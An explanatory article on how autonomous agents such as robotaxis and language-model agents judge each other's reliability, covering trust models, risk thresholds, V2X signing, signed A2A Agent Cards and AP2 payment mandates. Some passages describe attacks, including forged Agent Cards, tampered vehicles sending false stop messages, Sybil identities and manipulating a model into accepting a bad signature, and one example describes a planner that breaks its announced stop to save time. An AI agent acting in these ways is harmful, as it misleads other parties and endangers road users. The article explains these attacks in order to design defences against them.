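# Trust between AI agents: how autonomous systems judge each other's reliability and where people come in

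## What it means for one machine to trust another

Trust between AI agents means that one autonomous system relies on another that it did not build and cannot fully check. Computer scientists have studied it since the early 1990s, first in small programs that cooperated in simulations and later in online trade, self-driving vehicles and software that runs on language models. In each case, one system needs something from another, has incomplete evidence that it will get it, and has to act before better evidence is available.

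Suppose a self-driving taxi from one company and a self-driving delivery van from another reach an intersection without traffic lights at the same moment. The van announces that it will yield, using V2X (radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles or roadside equipment). The taxi has to decide whether to rely on that message. If it goes, both vehicles save a few seconds provided the van stops, but they collide if it doesn't. If the taxi waits, nobody gets hurt, but the van may be waiting too.

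Both vehicles are *agents*, systems that choose their own actions toward a goal. Each acts on behalf of a *principal*, which is a person or organisation. The taxi is the *trustor* because it has to decide whether to rely on the van, and the van is the *trustee*. The van's *reliability* is the true probability that it does a stated thing in a stated situation, for instance that it stops after announcing a stop, at an intersection like this one, on a dry road. The taxi does not know this probability. It has a *trust estimate*, which combines its current estimate of the reliability with the uncertainty around it. The estimate is based on *evidence*, meaning recorded cases in which the trustee did or did not do what a trustor relied on it to do. A van with a reliability of 0.995 fails about once in two hundred times, so it would usually stop in all of forty recorded meetings, and that record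 alone would not show the taxi that the van ever fails. Where the taxi has no record of its own, it may use the van's *reputation*, an estimate that it assembles from the reports of several other agents. If the estimate is too low, the taxi needs a *fallback*, a safe action for when it does not rely on the van, which in this case is to wait.

Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) describes a video from late October in which a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab blocked one another. Herger notes that robotaxis have been trained to cope with erratic human drivers, but that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. A Chinese trade-press item, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), places the scene on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. It cites the person who filmed the video, who said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed several times to make room.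 According to the same item, the cars could not communicate across brands. A shared radio channel would have let them exchange intentions, but each car would still have had to decide whether to act on what it received.

### Trust in someone, for something, in some situation

The statement "the taxi trusts the van" is incomplete unless it specifies what the taxi trusts the van to do, and when. The computer scientist Stephen Marsh wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), that he would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but certainly not to fly the plane. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo gives a software example in *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), where a program may be dependable at collecting data on a customer's purchases but not at keeping that data private.

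A single score for each agent leaves out the conditions that give the score its meaning, so a designer should include the action, the road and the weather in the taxi's record. But splitting the record this way leaves less evidence for each set of conditions. If forty meetings are divided evenly between wet and dry and between day and night, each combination has only ten.

Machines also rely on much that other machines never announce. Vehicles plan on each other keeping to their lanes, for example, though none broadcasts that it will. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported that in November 2026 a Waymo in Austin turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos.

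### Three ways trust fails

The van can let the taxi down through inability, through a wrong or false report, or through conflicting aims.

The simplest case is inability. The van's controller commands a stop, but the brakes are worn or the road is icy, and the van slides into the intersection.

A false report from the van misleads the taxi about the facts. The van's positioning may be off by a few metres, so that its message refers to the wrong intersection, or someone may have tampered with the van so that it announces stops it will never make. The taxi cannot tell from a single report whether the error is accidental or deliberate.

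Trust can fail when machines have conflicting aims. Suppose a delivery van signals to another machine that it will stop. The van is able to stop, and it planned to when it sent the message. Then a gap opens in traffic while the delivery is running late. The van may now drive on, because the delivery firm built its planner to put saving time ahead of doing what the van announced.

All three can end in the same collision, but they differ in how far evidence from one van or situation applies to another. Worn brakes belong to one vehicle and show up mostly in hard stops. A planner that breaks its announcements when it gains by doing so may be running in every van the firm owns, and a long clean record on quiet streets is weak evidence of how it will behave on a busy afternoon when it does stand to gain. The remedies also differ. The taxi can leave more room for a van with poor brakes and check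 doubtful reports against its own sensors, while conflicting aims call for penalties or binding rules.

Research on trust between people makes a similar division. *TrustMI* (2026), which examines how language-model assistants come to rely on their users, uses a 1995 framework by Mayer and colleagues in which trustworthiness consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. The worn brakes are a problem of ability, and the conflict of aims is a problem of benevolence. Integrity fits less well, because a van that sends a wrong message due to a bad position sensor violates no principle.

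### What verification and security leave over

Trust covers whatever the trustor has not checked. If the taxi could read the van's entire control program, confirm the state of its brakes and prove that the van would stop, it could go without needing to trust the van. Marsh likewise noted that if agents were transparent enough to reveal how far they trust others, there would be little need for trust. In Taddeo's everyday example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store is closed, and because Bob trusts her, he does not walk down the road to look. Trusting her saves him the walk but leaves him exposed if she is wrong.

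Most cases lie somewhere between proof and blind reliance. The taxi's radar can measure whether the van is slowing, and every metre of visible braking leaves less to take on trust. (The taxi is then relying on its radar, which it at least has long experience of.)

Security is a separate matter. A valid digital signature shows that the message came from the holder of the van's key and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show that the van will stop, and a van with a faulty sensor will send genuine messages that are wrong. Marsh pointed to the Internet Worm, a self-copying program that appeared a few years before his thesis and exploited "trusted host" connections, in which one computer admits another based on its identity. The identity could be correct and the traffic still hostile. The taxi does need security, because a record of forty good stops is useless if any vehicle can pose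 as the van that made them.

### Two early accounts

When Marsh wrote, most designers of multi-agent systems assumed that their agents would behave well. He thought this assumption would fail outside the laboratory, and proposed that each agent represent its trust in another as an explicit value, from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including +1. A value of zero means either that the other agent is a stranger or that the evidence about it is balanced. He excluded +1, which would represent blind trust, because he thought blind trust involves no consideration of the other agent and so isn't trust.

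Marsh distinguished an agent's general readiness to trust, its trust in a particular other agent, and its trust in that agent in a particular situation. He computed the last of these as a product:

situational trust = utility of the situation × its importance × general trust in the other agent

If the result exceeds a "cooperation threshold", the agent cooperates. One weakness of this formula is that trust rises with importance. With a utility of 0.5, an importance of 0.8 and general trust of 0.9, the taxi's trust in the van is 0.36. If the taxi's passenger is late for a flight and importance rises to 1, trust rises to 0.45, although the van is no more likely to stop. Two negative factors also multiply to a positive, so deep distrust in a harmful situation yields high trust. Marsh listed both problems himself, and he made the threshold depend on importance too. It is cleaner to estimate how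 likely the van is to stop and decide separately what likelihood is high enough. The thesis's lasting contribution is the general idea that an artificial agent can hold trust as a number, revise it with experience and act on it.

Four years later, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), of Italy's National Research Council, objected to treating trust as a bare number. In *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), they described trust as a mental state made up of beliefs and goals, as a bet that carries risk, and as the basis for deciding on *delegation*, which means handing a task, with some authority, to another agent or a person. The most important beliefs concern ability (the trustee can do the task) and willingness (it will do it). In a fuller statement, *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) calculated a degree of trust by multiplying the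 strengths of three beliefs: that the trustee has the opportunity to act, that it has the ability, and that it will go through with the action.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that equal probabilities can call for different decisions and different repairs, which is why it helps to separate the number into its components. Suppose a taxi is judging two vans. The first has an ability of 0.99 and a willingness of 0.90, and the second has an ability of 0.90 and a willingness of 0.99. Given the same opportunity, both products come to 0.891. The taxi should leave extra braking room for the second van, which has poor brakes, while the first van's unwillingness calls for a change in what its owner stands to gain. The formula assumes that the components are independent, which is doubtful for vehicles because a well-designed planner that detects worn brakes will also change which stops it attempts.

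### Whether machines trust or only predict

Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for machines. They argue that a machine that computes a probability and compares it with a cut-off is making a prediction, whereas trust requires a relationship between people. *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* (2010) describes both this position, which holds that only "reliance" applies to artificial agents, and the opposing position that trust can apply to them too. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust.

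The economist Oliver Williamson argued that even people in business merely calculate risks, so calling it trust adds nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. Their counterexample is an anxious father who wants to know whether his daughter is safe with a young man. He asks his son what the young man is like, rather than how probable an assault is, because he wants reasons on which to base an expectation.

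Taddeo answers sceptics about machine trust with an account that does not require mental states. In it, an artificial agent divides a trustee's successes by its attempts at a similar goal and relies on the trustee if the ratio passes a threshold. Trust then shows in its effect on the trustor, which reaches its goal with less effort and without supervising the trustee.

The taxi's builders don't need to settle the dispute over the word "trust", but someone has to decide what evidence the taxi needs before it may go rather than wait. The useful part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's account still applies without the mental vocabulary, because the van's "willingness" becomes a fact about what the delivery firm built its planner to pursue.

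### Vehicles and language-model agents

The two main cases are self-driving vehicles and *language-model agents*, which use a large language model to make decisions. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes trust between language-model agents as one agent's reliance on another's output. Its examples are ChatDev and MetaGPT, systems in which several agents divide up a software project. Each agent's output becomes the next agent's input with little checking of its meaning, so an early mistake can pass through several agents before any person looks at it.

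The most obvious difference is time. The taxi has a second or two, while a coding agent can usually stop to run a test or read its colleague's work, so much of its decision is about how much to check. Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule is to stop gathering evidence once the effort of getting the next piece would outweigh its value to the decision. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) built that trade-off into a game. Four agents each know the answer to one of four puzzles, and they escape only if one of them volunteers the complete password. Looking into another agent's puzzle costs a coin. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random, so endless caution isn't safe, just as it wasn't useful on the narrow street in Austin.

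Machines also differ in how often they meet the same partner. In a large city, the taxi may never meet the same van again, but if the vans run the same software, what it learns from one applies to the rest of the fleet until the next update. Taddeo adds that a trustee's record with others counts as evidence even at a first meeting. Language-model agents on a shared project deal with the same partners repeatedly, and Chen's play eleven games in a row, but they can use that history only if a designer gives them some memory of it.

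The cases also differ in how easily an agent can find out what happened. The taxi's sensors register within seconds whether the van stopped, but if the taxi hesitates and the van then goes, the record does not show what the van would have done had the taxi gone first. In Chen's game, an agent never directly observes a teammate's wrong answer and has to infer the error from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a volunteer who relied on the answer. Errors in ordinary software can be harder to discover, because a flaw may surface weeks after the agent that introduced it has finished its work.

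People set the reliability that the taxi must demand and vouch for the van's identity. They authorise some actions in advance, overrule others and test the system. Passengers and operators also have to judge how far to trust it. People also respond when an agent *escalates*, or passes a decision to a person. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars do this at broken traffic lights, and that their requests quickly overwhelmed the remote staff when a whole section of a city lost power. A Waymo attorney said the company had concluded that a car should sometimes go ahead without a reply and treat the dark intersection as a four-way stop, which leaves the car to judge the other vehicles itself.

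## Setting how reliable the other agent must be

How reliable the van must be before the taxi trusts it depends on what the taxi stands to gain and lose. The sociologist James Coleman gave the basic rule in the early 1980s in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, which treats trust as a bet. A trustor should bet if the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing exceeds the possible loss divided by the possible gain. In one of Coleman's examples, a London banker committed £200,000 during a phone call, with no contract, so that a Norwegian shipowner could get his ship out of an Amsterdam yard. Coleman doesn't say what the shipowner's future business was worth to the bank, but if it was £2,000, the banker needed odds better than 100 to 1, or a probability of repayment above about 0.99.

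### Rely, check or fall back

Coleman's bettor can only accept or refuse. The taxi can usually also check first, for instance by creeping forward until its radar shows the van braking. Let p be the van's reliability, G the gain if the taxi relies on the van and the van stops, L the loss if the van doesn't stop, and c the cost of a check. Assume for now that the check catches every failure, and count the fallback, waiting, as 0. The expected payoffs are:

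- rely unchecked: pG − (1 − p)L
- check first: pG − c, because the taxi pays for the check every time but goes only if the van is going to stop
- fall back: 0

Relying on the other agent is better than the fallback when pG exceeds (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(G + L). This is Coleman's rule in another form. Relying without checking is better than checking when (1 − p)L, the average loss a check would prevent, is below c. Checking is better than the fallback when pG exceeds c.

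If G = 10, L = 90 and c = 2, the taxi should fall back when p is below 0.2, check when p is between 0.2 and about 0.978, and rely on the other agent without checking when p is higher.

| Reliability p | Rely unchecked | Check first | Fall back | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −80 | −1 | 0 | Fall back |
| 0.50 | −40 | 3 | 0 | Check |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 0 | Check |
| 0.95 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | Check |
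| 0.99 | 9 | 7.9 | 0 | Rely |

The threshold for relying rather than waiting is 0.9, but it doesn't affect the taxi's choice here, because at 0.9 checking is better than either. The threshold matters when the taxi cannot check, or when a check costs more than GL/(G + L), which is 9 here.

Doctors face the same choice. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split the single threshold for treating a patient into two, one between doing nothing and testing, the other between testing and treating without a test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies this to children with fever in places where malaria is common. Without a test, fever alone justifies treatment, because the disease can kill and the drug is fairly cheap. A test is worth doing only if the result could change what the doctor does.

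Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) proved in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that two thresholds are also optimal for handling a language model's answers. The system rejects answers with low scores, accepts those with high scores and sends the rest to an expensive check, such as a person reading them. The proof assumes that the scores are *calibrated*, which means, for example, that about 90% of the answers scoring 0.9 are right. Calibration isn't enough, because a scorer that gives every answer the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check.

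### A bar of 0.999 on the road

Now let G = 1 and L = 999, so that the bar against waiting is 0.999. A van with a reliability of 0.995 falls short. Over a thousand meetings, the taxi would gain 995 and lose five times 999, or 4,995. Showing a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 stops without a failure.

The less the taxi loses by checking, the more reliable the van must be before the taxi should go without checking. If watching the van brake loses the taxi 0.1, a tenth of what it gains by going, then checking is worthwhile from p = 0.1 upwards, and going unchecked is better than checking only above about 0.9999. So in a driving manoeuvre, the trust estimate will mostly determine how the taxi checks (how slowly it approaches, how much braking it waits to see) and will seldom justify skipping the check.

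A ratio of 999 to 1 is probably too lenient. Suppose the taxi saves its passenger five seconds, worth 2.5 pence at £18 an hour, and a minor crash costs £5,000. The ratio is then 200,000 to 1, and the required reliability is 0.999995. The designer can lower this requirement by reducing the loss from failures, because L is the average loss after the taxi has done what it can to avoid a crash. If the taxi enters slowly enough to stop in time in 19 out of 20 failures, L drops to £250 and the required reliability to 0.9999, though the lower speed uses up some of the five seconds.

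### What the simple model leaves out

Real checks miss some errors. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) considers a check that catches a fraction v of errors, which raises reliability from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − v). If a coding agent is right 90% of the time and tests catch 80% of its errors, its reliability rises to 0.98. For a chain of three such agents with independent failures, overall reliability rises from 0.73 to 0.94. These figures assume that somebody repairs the errors the tests catch. For the taxi, a caught failure only means waiting. With G = 10, L = 90 and c = 2, a check that catches 80% of failures is better than waiting only when p is above 0.71, compared with 0.2 for a perfect check.

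In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that act on stored facts, such as a shipping address saved sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably use that address without checking it when sending printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The researchers proved that as the loss from an error grows, the best action can change from going ahead to checking first and then, if the check is imperfect, to declining without a check.

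Suppose the taxi estimates the van's reliability at 0.9 and has a check that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the van is going to stop. A pass raises the estimate to 0.994. That meets a threshold of 0.9 but not one of 0.999, so at the higher threshold the taxi would wait whatever the result, and the check isn't worth making. Two passes raise the estimate to 0.9997, so two checks can be worth making together even when neither is worth making alone. When Wang and colleagues let their system look two checks ahead in simulated tool-use tasks, the share of safe actions it carried out rose from 17% to 100%, with no harmful actions in either case. The calculation for the van assumes that the two checks err independently, which would not be true of two readings from the same misaligned radar.

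Reliability can also change with the stakes. *Risk and Trust* (Nickel and Vaesen, 2012) points out that the trustee often has more reason not to do what the trustor expects when more is at stake. A designer who raises L may therefore also have to lower p.

The loss may fall on people who had no part in the decision. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them no matter what, which can shift risk onto weaker road users. Suppose L = 90 covers only the taxi and its passenger, and a nearby cyclist stands to lose another 400. Counting the cyclist raises the required reliability from 0.9 to 0.98. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies a similar principle to hazardous industries. Its *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*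 counts any risk that a safety measure transfers to other people against the measure's benefits.

Expected-payoff calculations also assume that later gains can make up for any loss, which is false when the loss is a death. Designers can sometimes reduce L by making an action reversible. For example, L is much smaller for a coding agent that works on a copy of a database than for one that works on the original.

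Waiting can also cause losses. In Chen's puzzle game, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked its teammates almost six times a game even when the scripted teammate never erred. When that teammate sometimes failed, 99% of the deaths among the Gemini agents came from the penalty for nobody volunteering. If waiting causes a loss of 20, perhaps because the taxi has stopped on a level crossing, the reliability required in the first example falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

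Finally, the model treats each meeting as the last. Suppose a stranger either always keeps its word or never does, with even odds, and the taxi expects to meet it ten times. With G = 10 and L = 90, relying on it once has an expected payoff of −40. But half the time the trial succeeds and leads to nine more gains of 10, which adds 45 on average and brings the total to +5. A taxi that always refuses strangers would miss this gain. Where checking is possible, it is a far better way to learn. One check reduces the payoff by 2 but shows whether the stranger is reliable without exposing anybody to the loss, and the ten meetings are then worth 48 on average. Kiyani and colleagues build some learning into their algorithm, which sends a small random share of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the more resource-intensive check. Without those cases, the algorithm could not detect that an answer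 it accepted was wrong.

### The average estimate or a cautious one

The taxi has only an estimate of p. For a single decision, the average of that estimate is enough, because the expected payoff increases linearly with p and so doesn't depend on the spread around the average.

The spread of possible reliabilities matters when many decisions share the same error. For example, every van in one fleet might have a reliability of exactly 0.95, while a second fleet runs software that is either perfect, with probability 0.75, or stops only 80% of the time. The second fleet's average reliability is also 0.95. With a gain of G = 10 when a van stops and a loss of L = 90 when it doesn't, relying unchecked on a van from either fleet has an expected payoff of 5. Over a thousand meetings, the second fleet brings a gain of 10,000 if the software is good and an expected loss of 10,000 if it is bad. A taxi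 operator that looks only at the average accepts a one-in-four chance that relying on the second fleet is a mistake at every meeting.

A cautious lower bound, which the true reliability very probably exceeds, would be 0.8 for the second fleet and would rule out unchecked reliance. The lower bound is the better basis when errors are shared, harm is irreversible, the record is thin, or an attacker could have padded it. The average is good enough for choosing which of several agents should draft a summary, where mistakes do little harm and somebody soon notices them. However, the lower bound also excludes good newcomers along with bad ones.

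### Whether to put a price on safety

All these sums put crashes and saved seconds on one scale, and people disagree about doing that when lives are at stake.

Those in favour of putting a price on the risk of death can point out that governments already do so. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) values the prevention of a death at about £1 million. The figure applies to small reductions in risk across many people, and HSE says it is not the value of any real person's life. Driving always carries some risk, and Geisslinger and colleagues note that a car that accepted none would not move. A designer who accepts some risk but refuses to state a price still implies one by choosing a threshold, and may unknowingly imply a different one at every junction. HSE also reports the criticism that fixed limits often lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, at disproportionate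 cost.

The opposing view starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Its supporters worry that under the formula L/(G + L), the required reliability keeps falling as G rises. If L stays at 999 and G rises to 999, perhaps because the car is full of people who would pay almost anything to catch a flight, the taxi may go at anything better than even odds, even though the cyclist it might hit gains nothing from the flight. HSE makes the same objection, that weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk.

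A defender of pricing can reply that saving a few seconds is never worth that much, and that a correct L would include the harm to the cyclist. But safety then depends on whoever sets G and L, usually the company that profits from the gain. Even someone who accepts pricing in principle therefore has a good reason to want a fixed limit.

English law gives safety more weight than cost. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment under which an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered major chemical sites and mentioned ten as a possible upper value for the ratio of cost to benefit. Multiplying L by ten in the first example raises the required reliability from 0.9 to about 0.989.

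### A hard limit first, then optimisation

HSE combines the two views. Apart from exceptional cases, it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below one in a million, it usually asks for no further action. In between, whoever creates the risk must make it as low as is reasonably practicable, taking costs into account. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better.

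A designer can use a yearly limit on a passenger's risk of death to calculate how reliable other vehicles must be. Suppose a passenger makes 2,000 crossings a year that depend on another vehicle's promise, and one broken promise in 1,000 kills the passenger. To keep the risk within 1 in 10,000 a year, the other vehicles must keep their promises with a probability of at least 0.99995. For the one-in-a-million limit, the probability must be at least 0.9999995. These figures leave out every other risk the passenger faces from the taxi, so the real requirements are stricter.

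Several driving planners apply a limit before they optimise. Geisslinger and colleagues built one that generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision times the expected injury. It sets aside paths above a maximum acceptable risk, then chooses among the rest by a weighted sum of risk, comfort and progress. In one example, the car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the limit. If no path is acceptable, the planner minimises risk alone.

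*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) ranks several rules and gives each its own limit. In a simulated highway merge, avoiding a collision ranks above keeping a comfortable distance. Once a plan is within the collision limit, lowering that risk further does not improve its ranking, so a barely acceptable plan can beat a much safer one that is slightly less comfortable. Geisslinger's planner still counts risk below the limit, which is closer to HSE's approach and seems wiser when the limit is partly a guess. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also penalizes collision probability below its threshold of 0.05, and adds a very large fixed penalty above it.

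The choice of what to limit also matters. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives the usual formulation for safe reinforcement learning, which is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. But a manoeuvre that costs 10 every time has the same expected cost as one that costs 1,000 once in a hundred times and nothing otherwise. In the merging simulation, Wongpiromsarn uses conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen percentage of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1%, it is 10 for the first manoeuvre and 1,000 for the second.

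Wang and colleagues designed a gate for language-model agents that lets an action proceed only if its expected loss and its chance of serious harm are both within set limits. They also weigh the resources each further check would take against its likely effect on the decision. In the simulated tool-use tasks, the gate let no harmful actions through, while a system that ran every check let them through in 24% of cases, partly because some checks were unreliable. However, the gate approved an action in only 44% of cases, and when Wang and colleagues moved its decision rule to a second test environment, harmful actions got through in about 8%.

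Governments are still deciding what to require of automated vehicles. According to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), Great Britain's draft safety principles include behaving predictably around other road users and protecting vulnerable ones. An engineer has to turn principles like these into a number before an automated taxi can check whether a van meets them.

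## Checking who the other agent is and who authorised it

The taxi can judge whether the van meets the required reliability only if it knows which records are the van's. A record of forty good stops is no evidence if another vehicle can pose as the van that made them. The van must also be unable to change its name at will. Otherwise it could drop a bad record and return as a newcomer, and one operator could use many false names at once, known as Sybil identities.

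### Signatures and certificates

The usual remedy is a digital signature. The van has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. It condenses each message into a short fingerprint, called a *hash*, and combines the hash with the private key to make a signature. The taxi uses the public key to check whether the signature fits the message. The check fails if anyone changes even one digit of the message on the way, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

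The taxi still has to check whose key it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain holder or carries certain permissions. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation whose public key the taxi already stores. The taxi can accept a stranger's key if a chain of certificates leads back to such an authority, but it then depends on how carefully the authority checked the stranger.

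### Vehicles that sign without naming themselves

The IEEE 1609.2 standard sets out how vehicles sign V2X messages. In the American design, each vehicle broadcasts its position, speed, heading and braking about ten times a second. A message goes through four steps:

1. The van adds the time and a code for the type of message.
2. It signs the result with a private key that it keeps in tamper-resistant hardware.
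3. It attaches its certificate or, to save radio capacity, the hash of a certificate that it sent in full a moment earlier.
4. The taxi checks that the certificate comes from an authority it accepts, is in date, permits this type of message and is not on a list of revoked certificates. It then checks the signature and the time, because an attacker could otherwise record a genuine message and replay it later.

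By design, none of these steps identifies the van. If a car broadcast the same certificate all year, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow its owner from home to a clinic. Vehicles therefore use *pseudonym certificates*, which contain no name or number plate. Under the American Security Credential Management System, a car typically has 20 of them for each week and switches between them about every five minutes, changing its other radio identifiers at the same time. Several organisations share the work of issuing the certificates, so that no single one can link a certificate to a car.

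This protection also prevents the taxi from keeping a long record of the van. If they meet forty times in a year, the taxi will file nearly every stop under a different pseudonym.

One way around the problem is to keep a shared record for a group of vans. A certificate could state the van's fleet and software version without identifying the vehicle. One van will rarely make the roughly 3,000 faultless stops needed to meet a bar of 0.999, but 500 vans could reach that total with six stops each. The pooled record is good evidence about the software the vans share, though poor evidence about any one van's brakes. The group also has to be large, because a van has little anonymity if its fleet has only three in town.

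Alternatively, some vehicles could use a fixed identity instead of pseudonyms. This would reveal less private information for a driverless delivery van than for a family car. A robotaxi is a harder case, because an observer who sees a passenger get in could use the taxi's fixed identity to find out where the passenger got out.

The authorities also need a way to withdraw certificates from a vehicle that others have detected and reported for sending false messages. A car with three years' supply has 3,120 certificates, so listing each one would soon make the revocation list too long to distribute. Instead, each certificate contains a number derived from a secret seed, and a one-way calculation produces each week's seed from the previous week's. When the authorities publish this week's seed, every other vehicle can identify the reported vehicle's certificates for this week and all later ones.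 Nobody can run the calculation backwards, so the vehicle's earlier journeys stay private.

Europe's scheme has no such list for short-lived certificates. Instead, the authorities stop issuing certificates to the vehicle and let its existing ones expire. Under both schemes, the taxi will for a time accept messages from a vehicle the authorities already know to be bad. In Europe, this lasts until the vehicle's remaining certificates expire.

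### Signed Agent Cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol through which software agents from different makers exchange tasks. Its specification lets agents work from each other's declared capabilities without having to reveal their plans or tools. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its internet address and how to log in. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, points out that the card is a client's only source of information about the agent at first contact. Someone who alters it can redirect the client's requests to another computer, remove a login requirement or add skills that the agent lacks.

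A publisher can prevent this by signing the card, a procedure the Agentic AI Foundation describes in version 1.0 of the protocol. The publisher first puts the card into a standard form, with the entries in a fixed order and no stray spaces, because two files with the same content could otherwise have different hashes. It then signs that form and attaches the signature, the name of the key and an address where clients can fetch the key. The client puts the card it received into the same form, fetches the key and checks the signature.

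A forger can write a false card, sign it and give the address of their own key to verify the signature, which will then pass. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore advises operators to decide in advance which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys and how to handle revoked keys. Signatures are also optional, and a client that accepts unsigned cards gets little protection from them because an attacker can alter a card and delete its signature.

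With those precautions, a valid signature shows that a recognised publisher issued the card and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the agent has the skills listed on the card. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep behaving the same way, because the publisher can replace the language model behind the address without changing the card. If a company has checked two hundred code reviews by another firm's agent and the model is then replaced, those checks only show how well the agent worked with the old model.

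Engineers disagree about what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants at a recent standards meeting discussed how often people confuse a piece of software's identity with that of one running copy. For a record of reliability, the model version and its standing instructions probably matter more than either. A trustor can store these with each piece of evidence and give older evidence less weight when the version or instructions change. It could confirm the version through *remote attestation*, in which a computer's hardware signs a measurement of the software it is running, but this requires the publisher's cooperation.

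### Proof of authority

A shop may know which agent is placing an order without knowing whether the customer agreed to it. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares identifying an agent to knowing who is knocking, which doesn't settle whether to open the door. Flanagan adds that, conversely, an agent can prove it has permission without revealing who gave it.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, uses signed records called *mandates* to show what a customer has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes one mandate for the goods and another for the payment, each with an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits on what the agent may do later, and a closed one approves a particular purchase. If the customer is present, she signs the closed mandates herself. If she is away, she signs the open ones in advance, and these include the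 agent's public key so that no other agent can use them.

The sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows one payment of up to $200 to one shop within one hour, and the agent spends $199. Suppose the customer wants headphones and gives those limits to her assistant, a language-model agent. The assistant passes the job to a shopping agent at another company, which finds a pair for $199. A complete chain of proof would need these signatures:

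| Signer | What the signature covers | Link | In AP2 v0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The $200 limit, the shop, the hour and the assistant's public key | Customer to assistant | Yes |
| Assistant | The same or tighter limits and the shopping agent's public key | Assistant to shopping agent | No |
| Shop | The headphones and the price of $199 | Shop to its offer | Yes |
| Shopping agent | The hash of the shop's signed offer and the payment of $199 | Shopping agent to this purchase | Only if the customer's mandate names its key |
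| Shop and payment processor | Receipts for the order and the payment | Purchase to outcome | Yes |

The shop checks the mandate for the goods, and the credential provider, which supplies the card details, checks the mandate for the payment. Both must use ordinary code for these checks, and the screen where the customer gives her approval must not depend on a language model either. Otherwise, someone could manipulate a model into accepting a bad signature or showing her the wrong terms.

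The customer's open mandates contain only limits, but the closed mandates that approve the purchase are tied to a hash of the shop's offer. If the shop later raises the price, the hash will no longer match. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which fits AP2 into a wider shopping protocol, puts the shop's entire signed offer inside the mandate for the goods.

AP2 does not yet cover the second row because it leaves delegation between shopping agents for later. If the shopping agent signed the purchase, the shop would receive a signature from a key that the customer's mandate does not mention, and it would have to refuse. The assistant can avoid this by having the shopping agent bring back the offer and then signing the purchase itself, but the assistant is then responsible for checking what the other agent found.

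Longer chains of delegation need a rule that nobody can pass on more authority than they received. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) recommends that each step only narrow the authority. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Under this rule, the shop would apply the lowest spending limit in the chain, the earliest expiry time and only the permissions that appear at every step. If the assistant had set a limit of $150, the $199 purchase would fail.

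However, narrowing each agent's permission does not limit what the agents spend in total. The assistant could authorise two shopping agents to spend $150 each. Each limit is within the customer's $200, but together the agents can spend $300. To enforce the $200 limit, someone who sees both payments has to keep a running total. AP2's budget limit likewise works only if the verifier tracks earlier payments.

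Even a complete chain may not include the customer's own signature. AP2 allows an approved agent provider to sign an open mandate in her place, and the sample mandate carries a provider's key. The shop then has only the provider's word that she consented, which is weaker evidence than her own signature. The parties must also read the limits in the same way. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, and a program that confuses dollars with cents gets the limit wrong by a factor of a hundred.

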